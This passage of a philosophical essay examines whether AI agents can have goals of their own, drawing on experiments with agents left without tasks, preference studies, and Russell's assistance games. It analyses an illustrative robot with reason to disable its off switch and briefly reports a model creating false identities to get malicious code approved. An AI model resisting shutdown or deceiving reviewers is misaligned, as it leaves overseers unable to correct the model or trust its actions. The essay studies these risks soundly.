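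This defeats the claim that any outside origin disqualifies a goal, but the first premise is narrower. Evolution has no purposes for people to serve, whereas a developer does. Parents have purposes too, and some raise a child to take over the family firm. We don't usually consider the grown child's interest in the firm false unless the parents made it impossible for the child to consider anything else. So how much the other person controls, and by what means, seems to matter more than whether they had a purpose.

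*Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, by Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini, offers a test for whether a system has any mental states of its own. A marionette that makes all the movements of a person with beliefs and desires still has no mind, because each movement is explained by the puppeteer's beliefs and desires about that movement. A language model agent passes this test, since no developer has a belief about each thing it will do. But the test doesn't address how a system acquired its desires. A swindler who gets a pensioner to long for a worthless gold mine doesn't plan every step she takes to buy it. She acts on her own beliefs and desires, but there is still something wrong with how she came to want the mine.

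### The history of a goal and its present place

Philosophers disagree about whether such a history matters in itself. In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), Alfred Mele argued that it does, using the example of two philosophers. Ann works very hard because, over many years, she has come to value her work above almost everything else. Beth is just as talented but has other interests. Their dean hires brainwashers who give Beth the same values as Ann overnight. The next day Beth works as hard as Ann, examines her new values and approves of them.

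On a structural view, whether a goal is an agent's own depends only on the agent's present psychology. The best-known example is Frankfurt's theory of desires about desires, and he accepted that it makes no difference how a person came to have the desires she identifies with. On this view, Beth's devotion is as much her own as Ann's. Mele disagreed, because the brainwashers bypassed Beth's ability to assess and control her own values and left her practically unable to give up the new ones.

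John Christman proposed a different historical condition in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991). It requires that the person would not have resisted the way her desire developed if she had paid attention to it at the time. Her reflection must also be reasonably rational, and nothing may have impaired her ability to reflect. The child who grew up to love the family firm passes if she would have accepted her upbringing had she paid attention to how it was shaping her. Beth fails because, before she was brainwashed, she would have resisted it.

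These conditions give different verdicts on trained machines. Suppose three greenhouse robots can all examine their goals, and each approves of growing tomatoes.

| How the robot got the goal | Structural condition | Historical condition |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers trained it from random weights, and it has never had another goal | Met | Mele: training overrode no earlier values. Christman: uncertain |
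| It cared about bees until an engineer retrained it overnight | Met | Not met |
| It considered the case for growing food and was persuaded | Met | Met, if nobody manipulated its judgment |

Under the structural condition, a robot's training doesn't matter once the robot approves of the resulting goals. This is attractive because it treats machines and people alike. But an engineer could train the approval along with the goal, and the robot would then own whatever goal its maker wanted it to own. A robot that could not examine its goals would fail the condition, however long it had pursued them.

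Mele's objection to brainwashing does not apply to the first robot's initial round of training, because random weights have no values and no ability to assess any, so there is nothing to bypass. It might apply to later training, because by then there could be an agent whose judgment the training overrides. If so, the first goal that a model happened to acquire would, oddly, have a better claim to be its own than any correction to it. On the role-play account, however, a language model can play thousands of characters before its developers train it to be an assistant, and has not settled into any of them. If that is right, there may be no earlier self for that training to override.

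Christman's condition is hard to apply because the same training may produce both the robot's goal and the standards by which it judges that goal. If the robot says it would have accepted its training, that answer might itself be a result of the training. People have the same difficulty with their upbringing, and they escape it only partly, by meeting arguments and ways of life that their parents did not choose. A language model has some of this independence because it learns about fraud, indoctrination and good reasons from text by a great many people, most of whom had no stake in what its developer would later train it to do. If it used what it learned from them to assess its goal, and could reject the goal on that basis, its approval would be better evidence than a trained assurance that it was content.

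Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil hold that an agent's actions and goals must depend on its abilities, its surroundings and its "accessible history", meaning what it has learned and achieved as an individual. Those actions and goals must in turn change all three. In 2024 they judged that language models did not meet this standard but that adding memory and tools might help. A thousand copies of the robot could leave the factory with the same interest in tomatoes. If one of them kept a record of its summers, reviewed it, and gradually came to care about the bees it had watched, that interest would belong to its own history, unlike the interest in tomatoes it shared with the other copies. Its maker would still have supplied the capacity to develop interests, as parents and evolution do for people, but not this particular interest.

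## What current models do when the goal is left open

A robot that reviewed its summers and came to care about bees is still hypothetical, but researchers have given real language model agents memory, tools and plenty of time without giving them a task. If such an agent starts a project, there are at least four possible explanations.

- Training gave the model a goal of its own that nobody intended.
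- The model is imitating text about AI, which includes many stories about what a machine would do if people left it alone.
- The wording of the prompt suggested the project.
- Developers trained the model to play a character, such as a curious assistant, and the character would do this sort of thing.

More than one of these accounts can be true. On the role-play account, for example, if a character stays the same across conversations, its goals may be the best candidates for the system's own. Experiments can still narrow down the explanations. If rewording the prompt changes what agents do, the wording matters, and if different models do different things with the same prompt, the prompt can't be the whole explanation.

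### Ten cycles without a task

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google three times each, for ten cycles per run. At the end of each cycle, the agent wrote itself a note that became its input for the next cycle. It could also store memories and send messages to a human operator, but it couldn't run code.

Agents running OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 invented projects in all six of their runs. One o3 agent outlined how ants find routes and proposed an algorithm in which simulated ants also mark bad routes with "negative pheromones". It wrote a program to test the idea and, since it couldn't run the program, traced through the code and found four bugs. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote philosophy about its own nature in all three of its runs. The other models varied more. A Gemini 2.5 Pro agent predicted that it would start its next cycle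 by messaging the operator, but it read its own notes first. It then designed a better test of how well it could predict itself.

The prompt steered the agents toward exploration. Szeider told them that they could do what they wanted, but also described them as "designed for continuous exploration" and instructed them to choose what to explore. The operator had some influence too, as the Gemini agent picked emergence as its first topic after hearing that the point was to see "what emerges" when an agent has freedom. Still, every model got the same prompt, so the prompt doesn't explain why GPT-5 made things while Opus examined its own nature. Szeider thinks training on human text is the most plausible explanation and doesn't claim that the models are self-aware. Szeider also used settings that left little randomness in the models' choice of words, which weakens the similarity between runs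 of the same model as evidence of a stable interest.

The agents often described their work as exciting or significant, but this is poor evidence that they cared about it. Szeider asked each model to rate, from 1 to 10, how much inner experience the agent in each run had. For the Opus runs, GPT-5's ratings averaged 1.3 and Gemini's averaged 8.7.

Anthropic had seen something similar in a simpler setting. Its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report published with the model, described conversations between two copies of the model with no set topic. They almost always turned to consciousness and their own existence, and many of the conversations drifted into gratitude and spiritual language. Since the habit appears both in these conversations and in Szeider's solitary loop, it probably comes from the model's training. Philosophical musing about being an AI is what one would expect if the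 model were imitating text about AI, or if developers had trained it to be thoughtful and open about its nature.

### Problems in plain view

*Read and Ignore* (Kozachek and Srivastava, 2026) gave agents folders of realistic records, whereas Szeider's agents had only their own ideas to work on. The records covered a city dividing up a budget, a hospital planning its staffing, a college preparing a course catalogue, and a municipality monitoring its waterways. They contained problems for the agents to find, such as reviews that still needed a decision, gaps in the data, and unfair allocations visible only by comparing several files. Across ten models, 1,800 runs used open prompts such as "Do what you want" and 600 gave an explicit task, to write a short summary of the files. Each run lasted up to 50 turns.

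With open prompts, agents read the records in 96.9 per cent of runs but produced a file or set themselves a task in only 18.7 per cent. When explicitly told to summarise the records, they produced something in 86.0 per cent of runs, although half the time they hadn't read them.

The most relevant result for problem selection is that agents often noticed problems but rarely worked on them. Across nine of the models, agents mentioned at least one of the problems in 72 per cent of the open-ended runs but worked on one in only 4.3 per cent. They did no better when asked to look at the files and "see what needs doing", mentioning a problem in 59 per cent of runs and working on one in 3.1 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Kozachek and Srivastava tested only with this last prompt, worked on a problem in 87 per cent of its runs, though in 35 per cent it also wrote a file that contradicted the records.

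The agents may have been inactive partly because developers train assistants to wait for instructions. In about a third of the open-ended runs, the agent said it needed an instruction, but the experiment gave it no way to ask for one. Declining to meddle with a hospital's records might also be good judgment, but agents gave that kind of reason in less than 1 per cent of runs. In just over half, they wrote nothing and gave neither reason. Most of the models were small or already old, so the low figures don't show what the best models of late 2026 would do.

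Activity alone is also not evidence that a model has chosen a problem. Apertus, a small open model, produced something in 90 per cent of its open-ended runs but wrote only boilerplate in more than half of its runs.

### Thirty hours on an island

Stronger models can stay active for much longer. Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, put 13 agents running Claude Opus 4.7 on separate copies of a simulated island for thirty hours each. The island had hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring, but no score or objective. Every hour the island reset, and the agent kept only its own notes and programs.

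The agents climbed, stacked, threw and experimented. One spelled its name in cubes and later set up a bowling alley. Another laid out a different figure on the ground in each of 25 consecutive sessions, checking its list of earlier figures for shapes it hadn't tried. The figures included an anchor, a butterfly and a sailboat. A third took up juggling without being asked, set its own standard for what counted, and claimed a record of fifty cycles. It then checked the timings, found that the cube had never really been in the air, cancelled the record and started again under stricter rules.

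The agents also learned from these activities. Six discovered that a block flies much higher if the agent throws it while jumping, which the island's designers hadn't known was possible. When Cloos and colleagues later asked the agents to get as many objects as possible onto the highest peak in an hour, experienced agents averaged 10.3 objects and newcomers averaged 3.5. But experience could also narrow an agent's choices. One agent recorded as "verified" that jumping was useless for climbing, and it never got onto a raised platform.

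The instructions included a persona file describing the agents as curious and easily bored. Cloos and colleagues therefore ran five more agents without this file and with a much shorter prompt, and saw no clear difference in the range of activities. This suggests that the persona file was not the main cause, although five runs could easily miss a moderate effect. The agents still had other hints, such as a list of commands for jumping, placing and throwing. Building towers and target practice are fairly obvious things to try with those commands, a dozen cubes and a ring. Whenever an agent stopped, a program prompted it to continue doing whatever it wanted. Before the researchers introduced the hourly resets, agents tended to become idle after a few hours.

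Five agents running GPT-5.5 and five running Kimi K2.6 had the full persona file but did much less. The GPT-5.5 agents spent more time resting or tidying their files. The same description of a curious character led to different behaviour in different models, which suggests that Opus 4.7's training had given it some inclination to play. The experiment can't show whether that inclination belongs to the model or to the character Anthropic trained it to portray, or whether the two differ.

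Cloos and colleagues left their agents free not to choose anything, but *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) makes setting a task a fixed step in the agent's loop, so we can't infer from its agent's tasks whether it would set any if it didn't have to.

### Agents on a budget

Nothing on the island affected the agents' survival. In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) tried to give agents something at stake. They released six agents, running on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, onto the internet for about twelve weeks. Every call to the model used money from the agent's budget, and an agent that ran out of money counted as dead.

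At first the agents mostly reacted to messages. Their software came with a prompt stating that they had "no independent goals" and should not pursue self-preservation. In late April, Masumori and colleagues removed this instruction, described the agents as artificial life, and relabelled the transcripts so that the agents read their own past words as coming from "Self" instead of "Assistant". The share of unprompted messages then rose steeply. The old instruction may have been suppressing goals the models already had, or the agents may have been playing the part of artificial life because the new prompt described them that way. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate these explanations, and they made other changes during the same period. Running some agents with only the old instruction removed would have helped.

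The agents produced a lot that nobody had assigned, including essays, websites and more than a thousand pieces of music. But none earned enough to keep going before its initial balance ran out, so from 9 May the researchers paid them a basic income of $15 a day. The first money any of them earned independently was $5, from a stranger who bought a book of one agent's essays. They earned so little partly because websites that demand phone verification and CAPTCHAs leave an agent few ways to make money. But Masumori and colleagues also conclude that a model that solves assigned problems well is "markedly weaker" at finding and solving the ones that would keep it going.

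This result is disappointing for the idea that needs will lead agents to set their own problems. The agents' budgets gave them a kind of need, and they responded by saving money and changing strategy. But running out of money isn't much of a threat when the researchers top up the budget, and an agent has to understand what it needs before the need can guide its work.

### Scoring behaviour

One way to compare such experiments might be a scale of autonomy. Presgraves rates systems from 0 ("dormant") to 5 ("sovereign") on seven dimensions, one of which is the formation of goals. To score 4 while idle, a system has to pass his test of acting without a trigger. The test allows a regular signal that wakes the system, as long as the signal only provides computing time and doesn't determine what the system does.

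By that rule, the agents on the island might score well, because nobody could predict a butterfly made of cubes from an instruction to continue. But they would get the same score whether they had a goal of their own, were imitating stories about free machines, or were playing a curious character. Presgraves designed the scale to work without access to a system's internals, so it can't distinguish causes that lead to the same behaviour. It works better for identifying scheduled behaviour that looks like initiative.

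The distinction between a wake-up signal and a schedule is also partly a matter of judgment. Presgraves raised the idle goal-formation score of his own companion program from 3 to 4 after it gained new features in June 2026, and noted that a rater who rejected the distinction would score it lower. A language model computes nothing until a program calls it, so removing every trigger tests the surrounding program at least as much as the model.

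### Preferences on paper

If models have goals, those goals might show up as consistent preferences even when the models aren't pursuing anything. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and made them choose one. They asked about each pair in both orders, combined the answers, and tried to fit a utility function to the choices:

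$$p_{xy}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{m_x-m_y}{\sqrt{v_x+v_y}}\right)$$

- *p* is the probability that the model chooses outcome *x* over outcome *y*.
- *m* is the average utility of an outcome, and *v* is its variance, or how much that utility varies from one occasion to the next.
- Φ converts the result into a probability, using the normal distribution (the bell curve).

Suppose a model gives "the bees recover" an average utility of 1.5 and "the tomato harvest doubles" an average of 0.5, each with a variance of 0.5. The fraction is then 1, so the model should choose the bees about 84 per cent of the time.

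The fit improved as models got larger. The largest models had circular preferences, preferring *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*, in fewer than 1 per cent of the triples tested. When they answered open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, they named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time. Larger models were also more averse to futures in which their strongest preferences had reversed, as the goal-preservation argument would predict. These futures were hypothetical, however, and Mazeika and colleagues don't claim that the models resisted any actual change.

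Some of these preferences were unintended. GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American ones. Models from different developers also had more similar preferences the larger they were, which Mazeika and colleagues attribute to overlapping training data. This fits the view that the models absorbed much of their ranking from human text. The ranking could still be the models' own, since people who grow up in the same culture also tend to share values.

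The ranking may not exist outside the test. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked five models 180 survey questions. Reversing the order of the answers, or asking for a number instead of words, often changed the responses by more than the typical difference between countries in the human survey. They also report that the main findings of Mazeika and colleagues did not hold up when a model could answer that it was indifferent. Asking about each pair in both orders keeps a habit of picking "A" from being mistaken for a preference, but it doesn't show what a model would answer if indifference were an option.

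Newer studies support parts of both views. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) cites a study of how ChatGPT ranks places, in which 97 per cent of answers stayed the same when the order was swapped. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) tested 30 models with 960 prompts each and found that their choices between smaller rewards now and larger ones later were unstable. So a model may have firm preferences on some subjects and hardly any on others.

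*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) examines whether inconsistencies in a model's choices are just noise. Suppose a model chooses *x* over *y* 70 per cent of the time and *y* over *z* 80 per cent of the time. If these choices came from a single ranking plus the same random noise for every outcome, the model should choose *x* over *z* at least 80 per cent of the time. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b broke this rule when choosing between moral dilemmas, and the inconsistencies generally remained when the prompt and the order of the options were fixed. Several rankings predicted the choices better than one. This looks more like a group of characters who disagree than one agent with shaky judgment, although the result doesn't identify what the separate rankings represent.

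### Whether preferences motivate

Even a perfectly consistent ranking might not influence what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first repeated the forced-choice test on seven models and found that the fitted utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of choices they hadn't been fitted to. They then asked the same models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low. A panel of AI judges compared the entries without knowing which outcome was attached to each.

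| What differed between the two prompts | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome, compared with low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Appeal to make a strong effort, compared with no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer, compared with "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause, compared with no cause | 40.5% |

The models worked no harder for outcomes they had said they preferred, though they could have done better work, since an appeal for effort improved it. The sponsor's cause did have some effect, because harmful causes made the work worse. A model might have doubted that the sponsor existed, or treated the prize as irrelevant to a job it should do well anyway. But on this evidence, a preference that predicts almost every answer on a questionnaire can still have no measurable effect on effort. The wording of the prompt and the role assigned to the model both had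 more influence.

Preferences about tasks may be more closely connected to behaviour. For the Claude Opus 4 system card, Anthropic offered the model pairs of tasks, with the option of doing neither, and found that it avoided harmful tasks. Zhou and Ackerman cite work by Slama and colleagues (2026) in which models' preferences matched their refusals and their donation advice, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. An aversion to harmful work does affect what a model does, but developers train assistants to have that aversion, so it is weak evidence of a goal that nobody gave the model.

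### Looking inside a model

Another approach is to look for a goal in the model's internal states. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied gpt-oss-20b as it moved through mazes one square at a time towards a goal square. They first compared its moves with the optimal ones. Like maximum entropy goal-directedness, this comparison requires the observer to propose a goal. About 97 per cent of the model's moves were optimal on the smallest mazes, and about 79 per cent on the largest. Rotating or mirroring a maze made no significant difference.

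They then trained small networks, called probes, to reconstruct the maze from the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it works. The best probe identified about 70 per cent of the squares and located the agent and the goal to within two squares on average. Other probes predicted the agent's next move correctly 41.5 per cent of the time from activations before the model had reasoned about the maze, and 66.5 per cent of the time from activations afterwards, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. The maze itself became harder to reconstruct after the reasoning. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's focus from the layout to the next step.

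This lets the researchers distinguish mistakes about the maze from a lack of interest in the goal. On average, about 58 per cent of the wrong moves would have been right if the maze had matched the probe's map. The idea is useful, but the evidence for it is limited. The real maze still predicted the agent's moves slightly better than the reconstructed one did. When the researchers replaced activations with ones from a maze where the agent or the goal was elsewhere, the model's behaviour changed only if they replaced them in every layer at once. A probe can find information that the model doesn't use, so these results don't establish that the map guides the moves.

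The goal was in the prompt, so the study mainly shows what happens inside an agent as it pursues an assigned goal. The exception is an experiment with keys. When a key opened a door that blocked the way, the agent always collected it. When there was no door, the agent still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards it. When one of two equally short routes had a useless key on it, the agent took the key 67 per cent of the time. It reached the goal slightly less often than in the same maze without a key.

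Arghal and colleagues suspect that gpt-oss-20b had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Langosco and colleagues' key-collecting agent was also drawn to keys, but its training rewards explained why, whereas gpt-oss-20b probably picked up the attraction from text. Nobody told the model to seek keys, and its attraction to them sometimes competed with the goal it had been given. This may be the clearest case in any of these experiments of something like a goal that nobody gave, though only in a limited sense, because a model can be drawn to keys without deciding that they are worth having.

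### From noticing a problem to taking it up

These experiments show that some current models can find things to do without a task, and that what they do depends heavily on the model. The prompt therefore can't be the only cause, though the changes in OpenLife suggest it can make a large difference. None of the experiments distinguishes a model's own goals from imitation or a trained character.

Agents left to choose their own problems seem to fall short mainly after they notice one. Most of Kozachek and Srivastava's agents mentioned a problem in the records but did nothing about it, and the agents in OpenLife knew they were running out of money but rarely found useful work that would help. Claude Opus 4.7 took up problems of its own on the island and sometimes worked on them for hours. But it had no other work there, and nobody would have minded if it had failed, so we don't yet know whether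 it would give up anything to work on a problem it had chosen.

An experimenter could test whether an agent takes on problems of its own by giving it real work and leaving an unrelated problem in view. A language model agent might manage a greenhouse's orders while the daily logs recorded that its bumblebees were dying. Looking into the deaths would use up part of the agent's budget for its assigned work. The experimenter could vary the persona, remove any mention of curiosity, and erase the agent's notes about bees, as Cloos and colleagues erased their agents' notes about throwing. If the agent kept returning to the bees under all these conditions, even though this left less of its budget for assigned work, the wording of the prompt would no longer be a good explanation. If it also changed its approach when the deaths continued, and stopped when the bees recovered, it would be hard to deny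 that it had taken on the problem, even if its interest came from training.

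## Whether a system with its own goals could still serve people

An agent that kept neglecting its assigned work to return to the bees would probably have taken on a problem of its own. It would also give the greenhouse owner a reason to replace it. The AI researcher Stuart Russell has proposed a way to design machines that would keep serving people however capable they became. Montemayor argues that no genuinely intelligent machine could be like that.

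### Russell's beneficial machines

In what Russell calls the standard model of AI, people give a machine an objective and the machine looks for the best way to achieve it. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell explains that this gets riskier as machines improve, because people can rarely specify everything they care about. For example, programs that select posts for social media typically aim to maximise clicks. They can do this by learning what people like, or by manipulating people so that their clicks become easier to predict.

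Russell would build machines on three different principles.

- The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
- The machine is uncertain at first what those preferences are.
- Human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them.

Assistance games are a formal model of how a system could serve people. A person and a robot share a payoff, but only the person knows what it depends on. The robot starts with a range of guesses about this and revises them as it watches what the person does.

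Suppose the greenhouse robot is deciding whether to spray for whitefly. It estimates a 60 per cent chance that its owner would be glad, which it scores as +10, and a 40 per cent chance that she would be upset, which it scores as −10.

| What the robot does | Expected value to the owner |
|---|---|
| Sprays at once | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 |
| Switches itself off | 0 |
| Announces its plan and lets her switch it off | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 |

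Waiting is best because the owner knows whether she wants the spraying and the robot doesn't. If *U* is what an action is worth to her, the general rule is

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]\;\ge\;\max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0)$$

The left side is the value of letting her decide, and the right side is the value of the better choice the robot could make alone. The two sides are equal only if the robot is already sure whether the action would be good for her, so a robot that is unsure has a reason to leave its off switch working.

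The proposal is still mostly theoretical. *AssistanceZero* (2025) shows that researchers can solve complex assistance games, but describes them as a little-studied way to train AI assistants, partly because they require a good model of how people respond to the AI. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that the proposal assumes a person has a definite set of preferences and leaves the robot uncertain only about what they are. Russell accepts that people's preferences change, and says that how to stop machines from changing them to make them easier to satisfy is an open problem.

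### The dilemma

Montemayor's objection would apply even if the engineering worked perfectly.

1. A generally intelligent agent is autonomous.
2. An autonomous agent is not subservient to anyone else's goals.
3. A machine that is beneficial in Russell's sense is subservient to human goals.
4. Therefore no generally intelligent machine is beneficial in Russell's sense.

This leaves people with a dilemma. Genuine AGI will not be subservient to their goals, but if they don't build it, they may miss opportunities for human flourishing. Montemayor accepts that an intelligent agent can depend on others to some degree, as a pupil depends on a teacher, but holds that "absolute subservience is incompatible with genuine intelligence".

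The argument is valid only if "autonomous" has the same meaning throughout. A general intelligence does need operational autonomy, since a machine that had to ask about every step would be of little use. But a system can have operational autonomy and still serve people completely, as a self-driving taxi does. An agent with full autonomy decides on its own final goals, so nobody can be certain that it will keep serving people's goals. However, it is far from obvious that a general intelligence must be autonomous in this sense. Montemayor seems to mean something close to full autonomy, because the definition includes the freedom to determine which problems are important. The argument then depends mostly on the claim that general intelligence requires autonomy.

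"Subservient" is ambiguous too. It could mean obeying every order, which Russell's machines wouldn't do. In a passage that Montemayor quotes, Russell expects machines to refuse some requests so that people don't become helpless by relying on them. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues worked out when such a machine should disobey. They compared a robot that follows every order with one that treats orders as evidence of what a person wants and then does whatever seems best for that person.

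They proved that the ideal version of the second robot never does worse on average than the obedient one, and that it obeys every order only if the person never makes mistakes. In the spraying example, if the owner presses the wrong button 10 per cent of the time, letting her decide is worth 5 instead of 6, which is still better than spraying at once. But the robot defers to her less as it gets to know her better. If it has watched her for years and is 95 per cent sure that she would be glad, spraying at once is worth 9 and letting her decide is worth only 8.5, so it sprays without waiting.

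This is a good result only if the robot's model of what she cares about is right. Milli and colleagues found that a robot whose model leaves out something the person cares about obeys less than it should. If the greenhouse robot didn't know that people can care about bees, it would treat an order not to spray as a mistake. Adding irrelevant considerations to the robot's model made it more obedient, so they recommend including too many rather than too few.

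Russell's machine is therefore subservient in a narrower sense. Its only final goal is to satisfy human preferences, and it can't choose another. A fully autonomous agent can't be subservient in this way. But Dennis's point about goals that leave a lot open applies here, because a machine that has to work out what people want, and sometimes refuse what they ask for, has a great deal to decide. Whether it counts as autonomous depends on whether autonomy requires being able to give up one's highest goal.

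### Helping by choice

A vet who could have been a banker serves her patients and their owners without being subservient, because she chose the goal of helping them and could give it up. An artificial agent with full autonomy could in principle choose to help people in the same way. The dilemma therefore shows only that such an agent's help would be voluntary, not that the agent would be useless or hostile to people.

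Some developers already aim for something like this. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how Anthropic wants its model Claude to think and act. Anthropic generally prefers good values and judgment to strict rules, and it explains its reasons so that Claude can understand them well enough to construct any such rules itself. On Korsgaard's account, the aim of helping could then become Claude's own, although the training that gave Claude this aim may also have produced its approval of it.

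Designing a machine to want to help also raises a moral question. Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, argues that if AI systems came to have moral status, meaning that their interests mattered for their own sake, designing them as willing servants would violate their autonomy. Petersen, in *The ethics of robot servitude*, defends designing robots that want to serve human ends. They disagree about whether it is wrong to give someone a desire to serve, a question close to the dispute about whether a goal's history affects whose goal it is.

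If the vet grows tired of animals, her patients can see another vet, but people who depended on a far more capable agent might have no alternative if it changed its mind. This practical risk is why Russell wants machines that are "provably beneficial" and doesn't rely on their goodwill.

An agent could also show initiative without choosing its final goal. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) describes a proactive assistant that stays uncertain about its user's needs and always leaves the user a way to correct, redirect or stop it. Such an assistant might find a new problem on the greenhouse owner's behalf, such as the dying bees, and tell her about it before she asked.

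### What AI achieved in 2026 on problems that people chose

The claim that general intelligence requires full autonomy has become harder to defend. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The problem had interested Alpöge since he was a student, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). He directed the work, starting with an easier version of the problem and then moving to a setting where he hoped to combine two ideas. He says Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is about 17 million lines of code that a computer can check.

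Riemann posed the problem, and Alpöge chose to work on it. Nothing in the account suggests that Claude needed a goal of its own to contribute a decisive idea. The same is true of the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which people had also chosen to work on long before. Solving extremely hard problems evidently doesn't require the freedom to choose them.

This evidence is limited to mathematics, where it is unusually easy to tell whether an answer is right. Alpöge also made some of the choices about direction that an independent researcher would have to make. And knowing that a statement is true can leave people wondering why, so somebody still has to decide which explanations are worth having. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he called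 an "unreadable travesty of slop". By contrast, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported in October that human experts had unpacked an AI proof of a weaker statement.

Montemayor could answer that Claude's intelligence is only extensionally equivalent, because it matches or exceeds human performance without human motives. That would protect the claim that genuine intelligence requires autonomy, but mostly by definition. It would also make the dilemma less severe. Not building autonomous AGI was supposed to mean missing opportunities, but AI is already providing some of them, including proofs that mathematicians had sought for generations, while people choose the problems.

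### Why an assigned goal can also be dangerous

Montemayor also claims that fully subservient AI poses no more than "standard industrial risk", the kind that existing laws on factories and chemicals cover. This may be true of a machine that does what people want, but a machine that pursues exactly the goal it was given can be much more dangerous if that goal differs from what they want.

The reason is instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue some of the same means. An agent can achieve almost any goal more easily with more resources, and it can achieve hardly any goal once it is switched off. One application is the argument that an agent will protect its final goal from change.

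Suppose the greenhouse robot expects to grow 5,000 kilograms of tomatoes in each of ten seasons, and there is a 10 per cent chance that its owner will switch it off after the first. If switched off, it would lose nine seasons' harvest, or 45,000 kilograms, so the risk reduces its total harvest by 4,500 kilograms on average. If disabling the switch takes an hour that it would otherwise spend pruning, the robot has a strong reason to disable it. The owner's instruction to grow tomatoes is enough to create that reason, even though the robot has no wish to live and no goal of its own.

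Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that people draw much too strong a conclusion from this. Power may help an agent achieve many goals, but it doesn't follow that the agent will pursue power, let alone permanently disempower humanity to get it. Money is useful for most human purposes, yet most people wouldn't rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about fairness and other people. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals, but doubts that it predicts much. Without knowing an agent's final goals, we often can't tell which options would give it more power. The prediction is more informative for an agent with a good chance of getting almost absolute power.

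Thorstad's reply is reassuring only if AI systems have other values that restrain them. As evidence that they do, Thorstad told GPT-4o to imagine that it was superintelligent and that its sole aim was to cure cancer quickly. Asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But models' answers to questions can be a poor guide to their behaviour. Thorstad also thinks a language model is unlikely to hoard useless keys, as a simple game-playing agent did, because it can explain why that would be a mistake. Yet the language model gpt-oss-20b sometimes took detours for useless keys in mazes. Thorstad is right that such examples don't establish the strongest claims, since a wasted detour is far from a catastrophe, but they do show that being able to explain a mistake doesn't always prevent a model from making it.

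An AI also doesn't have to seek power over humanity to pose more than ordinary industrial risk. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was pursuing a goal set by its testers when it created false identities to get malicious code approved, which is unlike anything a faulty boiler does. Montemayor could reply that a machine that deceives people isn't fully subservient. But then the claim about ordinary risk covers only machines that already do what everyone affected by them would want, and those are difficult to build.

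A perfectly obedient machine has dangers too, because it will serve whoever controls it. Montemayor warns elsewhere in the book that a few powerful people could keep AI as an industrial or military secret and use it against everyone else. Russell's principles also leave open how a machine that serves many people should decide between their conflicting preferences. Montemayor objects that engineers and investors have no special authority to make that decision for everyone.

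### Shared needs and joint attention

Montemayor doesn't conclude that autonomous AGI must be a threat. People are autonomous too, and they cooperate, partly through joint attention, which is attending to the same thing together. If two friends in a park both notice a squirrel and one points at it, they will probably agree about where it is, because they are looking at the same real squirrel. What else about the squirrel matters to them depends on their larger project. Biologists might try to identify its species, while friends might just find it funny.

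Montemayor thinks values can converge in a similar way. People have similar needs, so they attend to similar things and come to value similar projects, such as keeping a friendship going. An AGI with needs like ours might attend to the same things and arrive at compatible values. Compatible values would not make it subservient, and Montemayor accepts that nobody could guarantee success in advance.

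An AGI may have very different needs from people's. Minai (2025) points out in *Bounded Alignment* that people can make sense of even a bee or an octopus because all animals share a basic biology, many of the same hazards and some of the same drives. An AGI might not be vulnerable to poison, form family ties or age on anything like a human timescale, and it might be able to copy its own mind. If common needs bring values together, an AGI would have less in common with people than any animal does.

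Shared needs and shared attention can also lead to conflict. A fox and a farmer may both watch the same hen, and both need to eat. If the greenhouse robot and its owner's family depended on one limited supply of electricity, they would have a reason to compete for it. People often resolve such conflicts through sympathy as well as bargaining, but Montemayor holds that a machine without a living body can't have real empathy. Joint attention might therefore help an AGI and its owner agree on how many bees had died, but it might not make the AGI care about the deaths.

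### Accepting imperfect alignment

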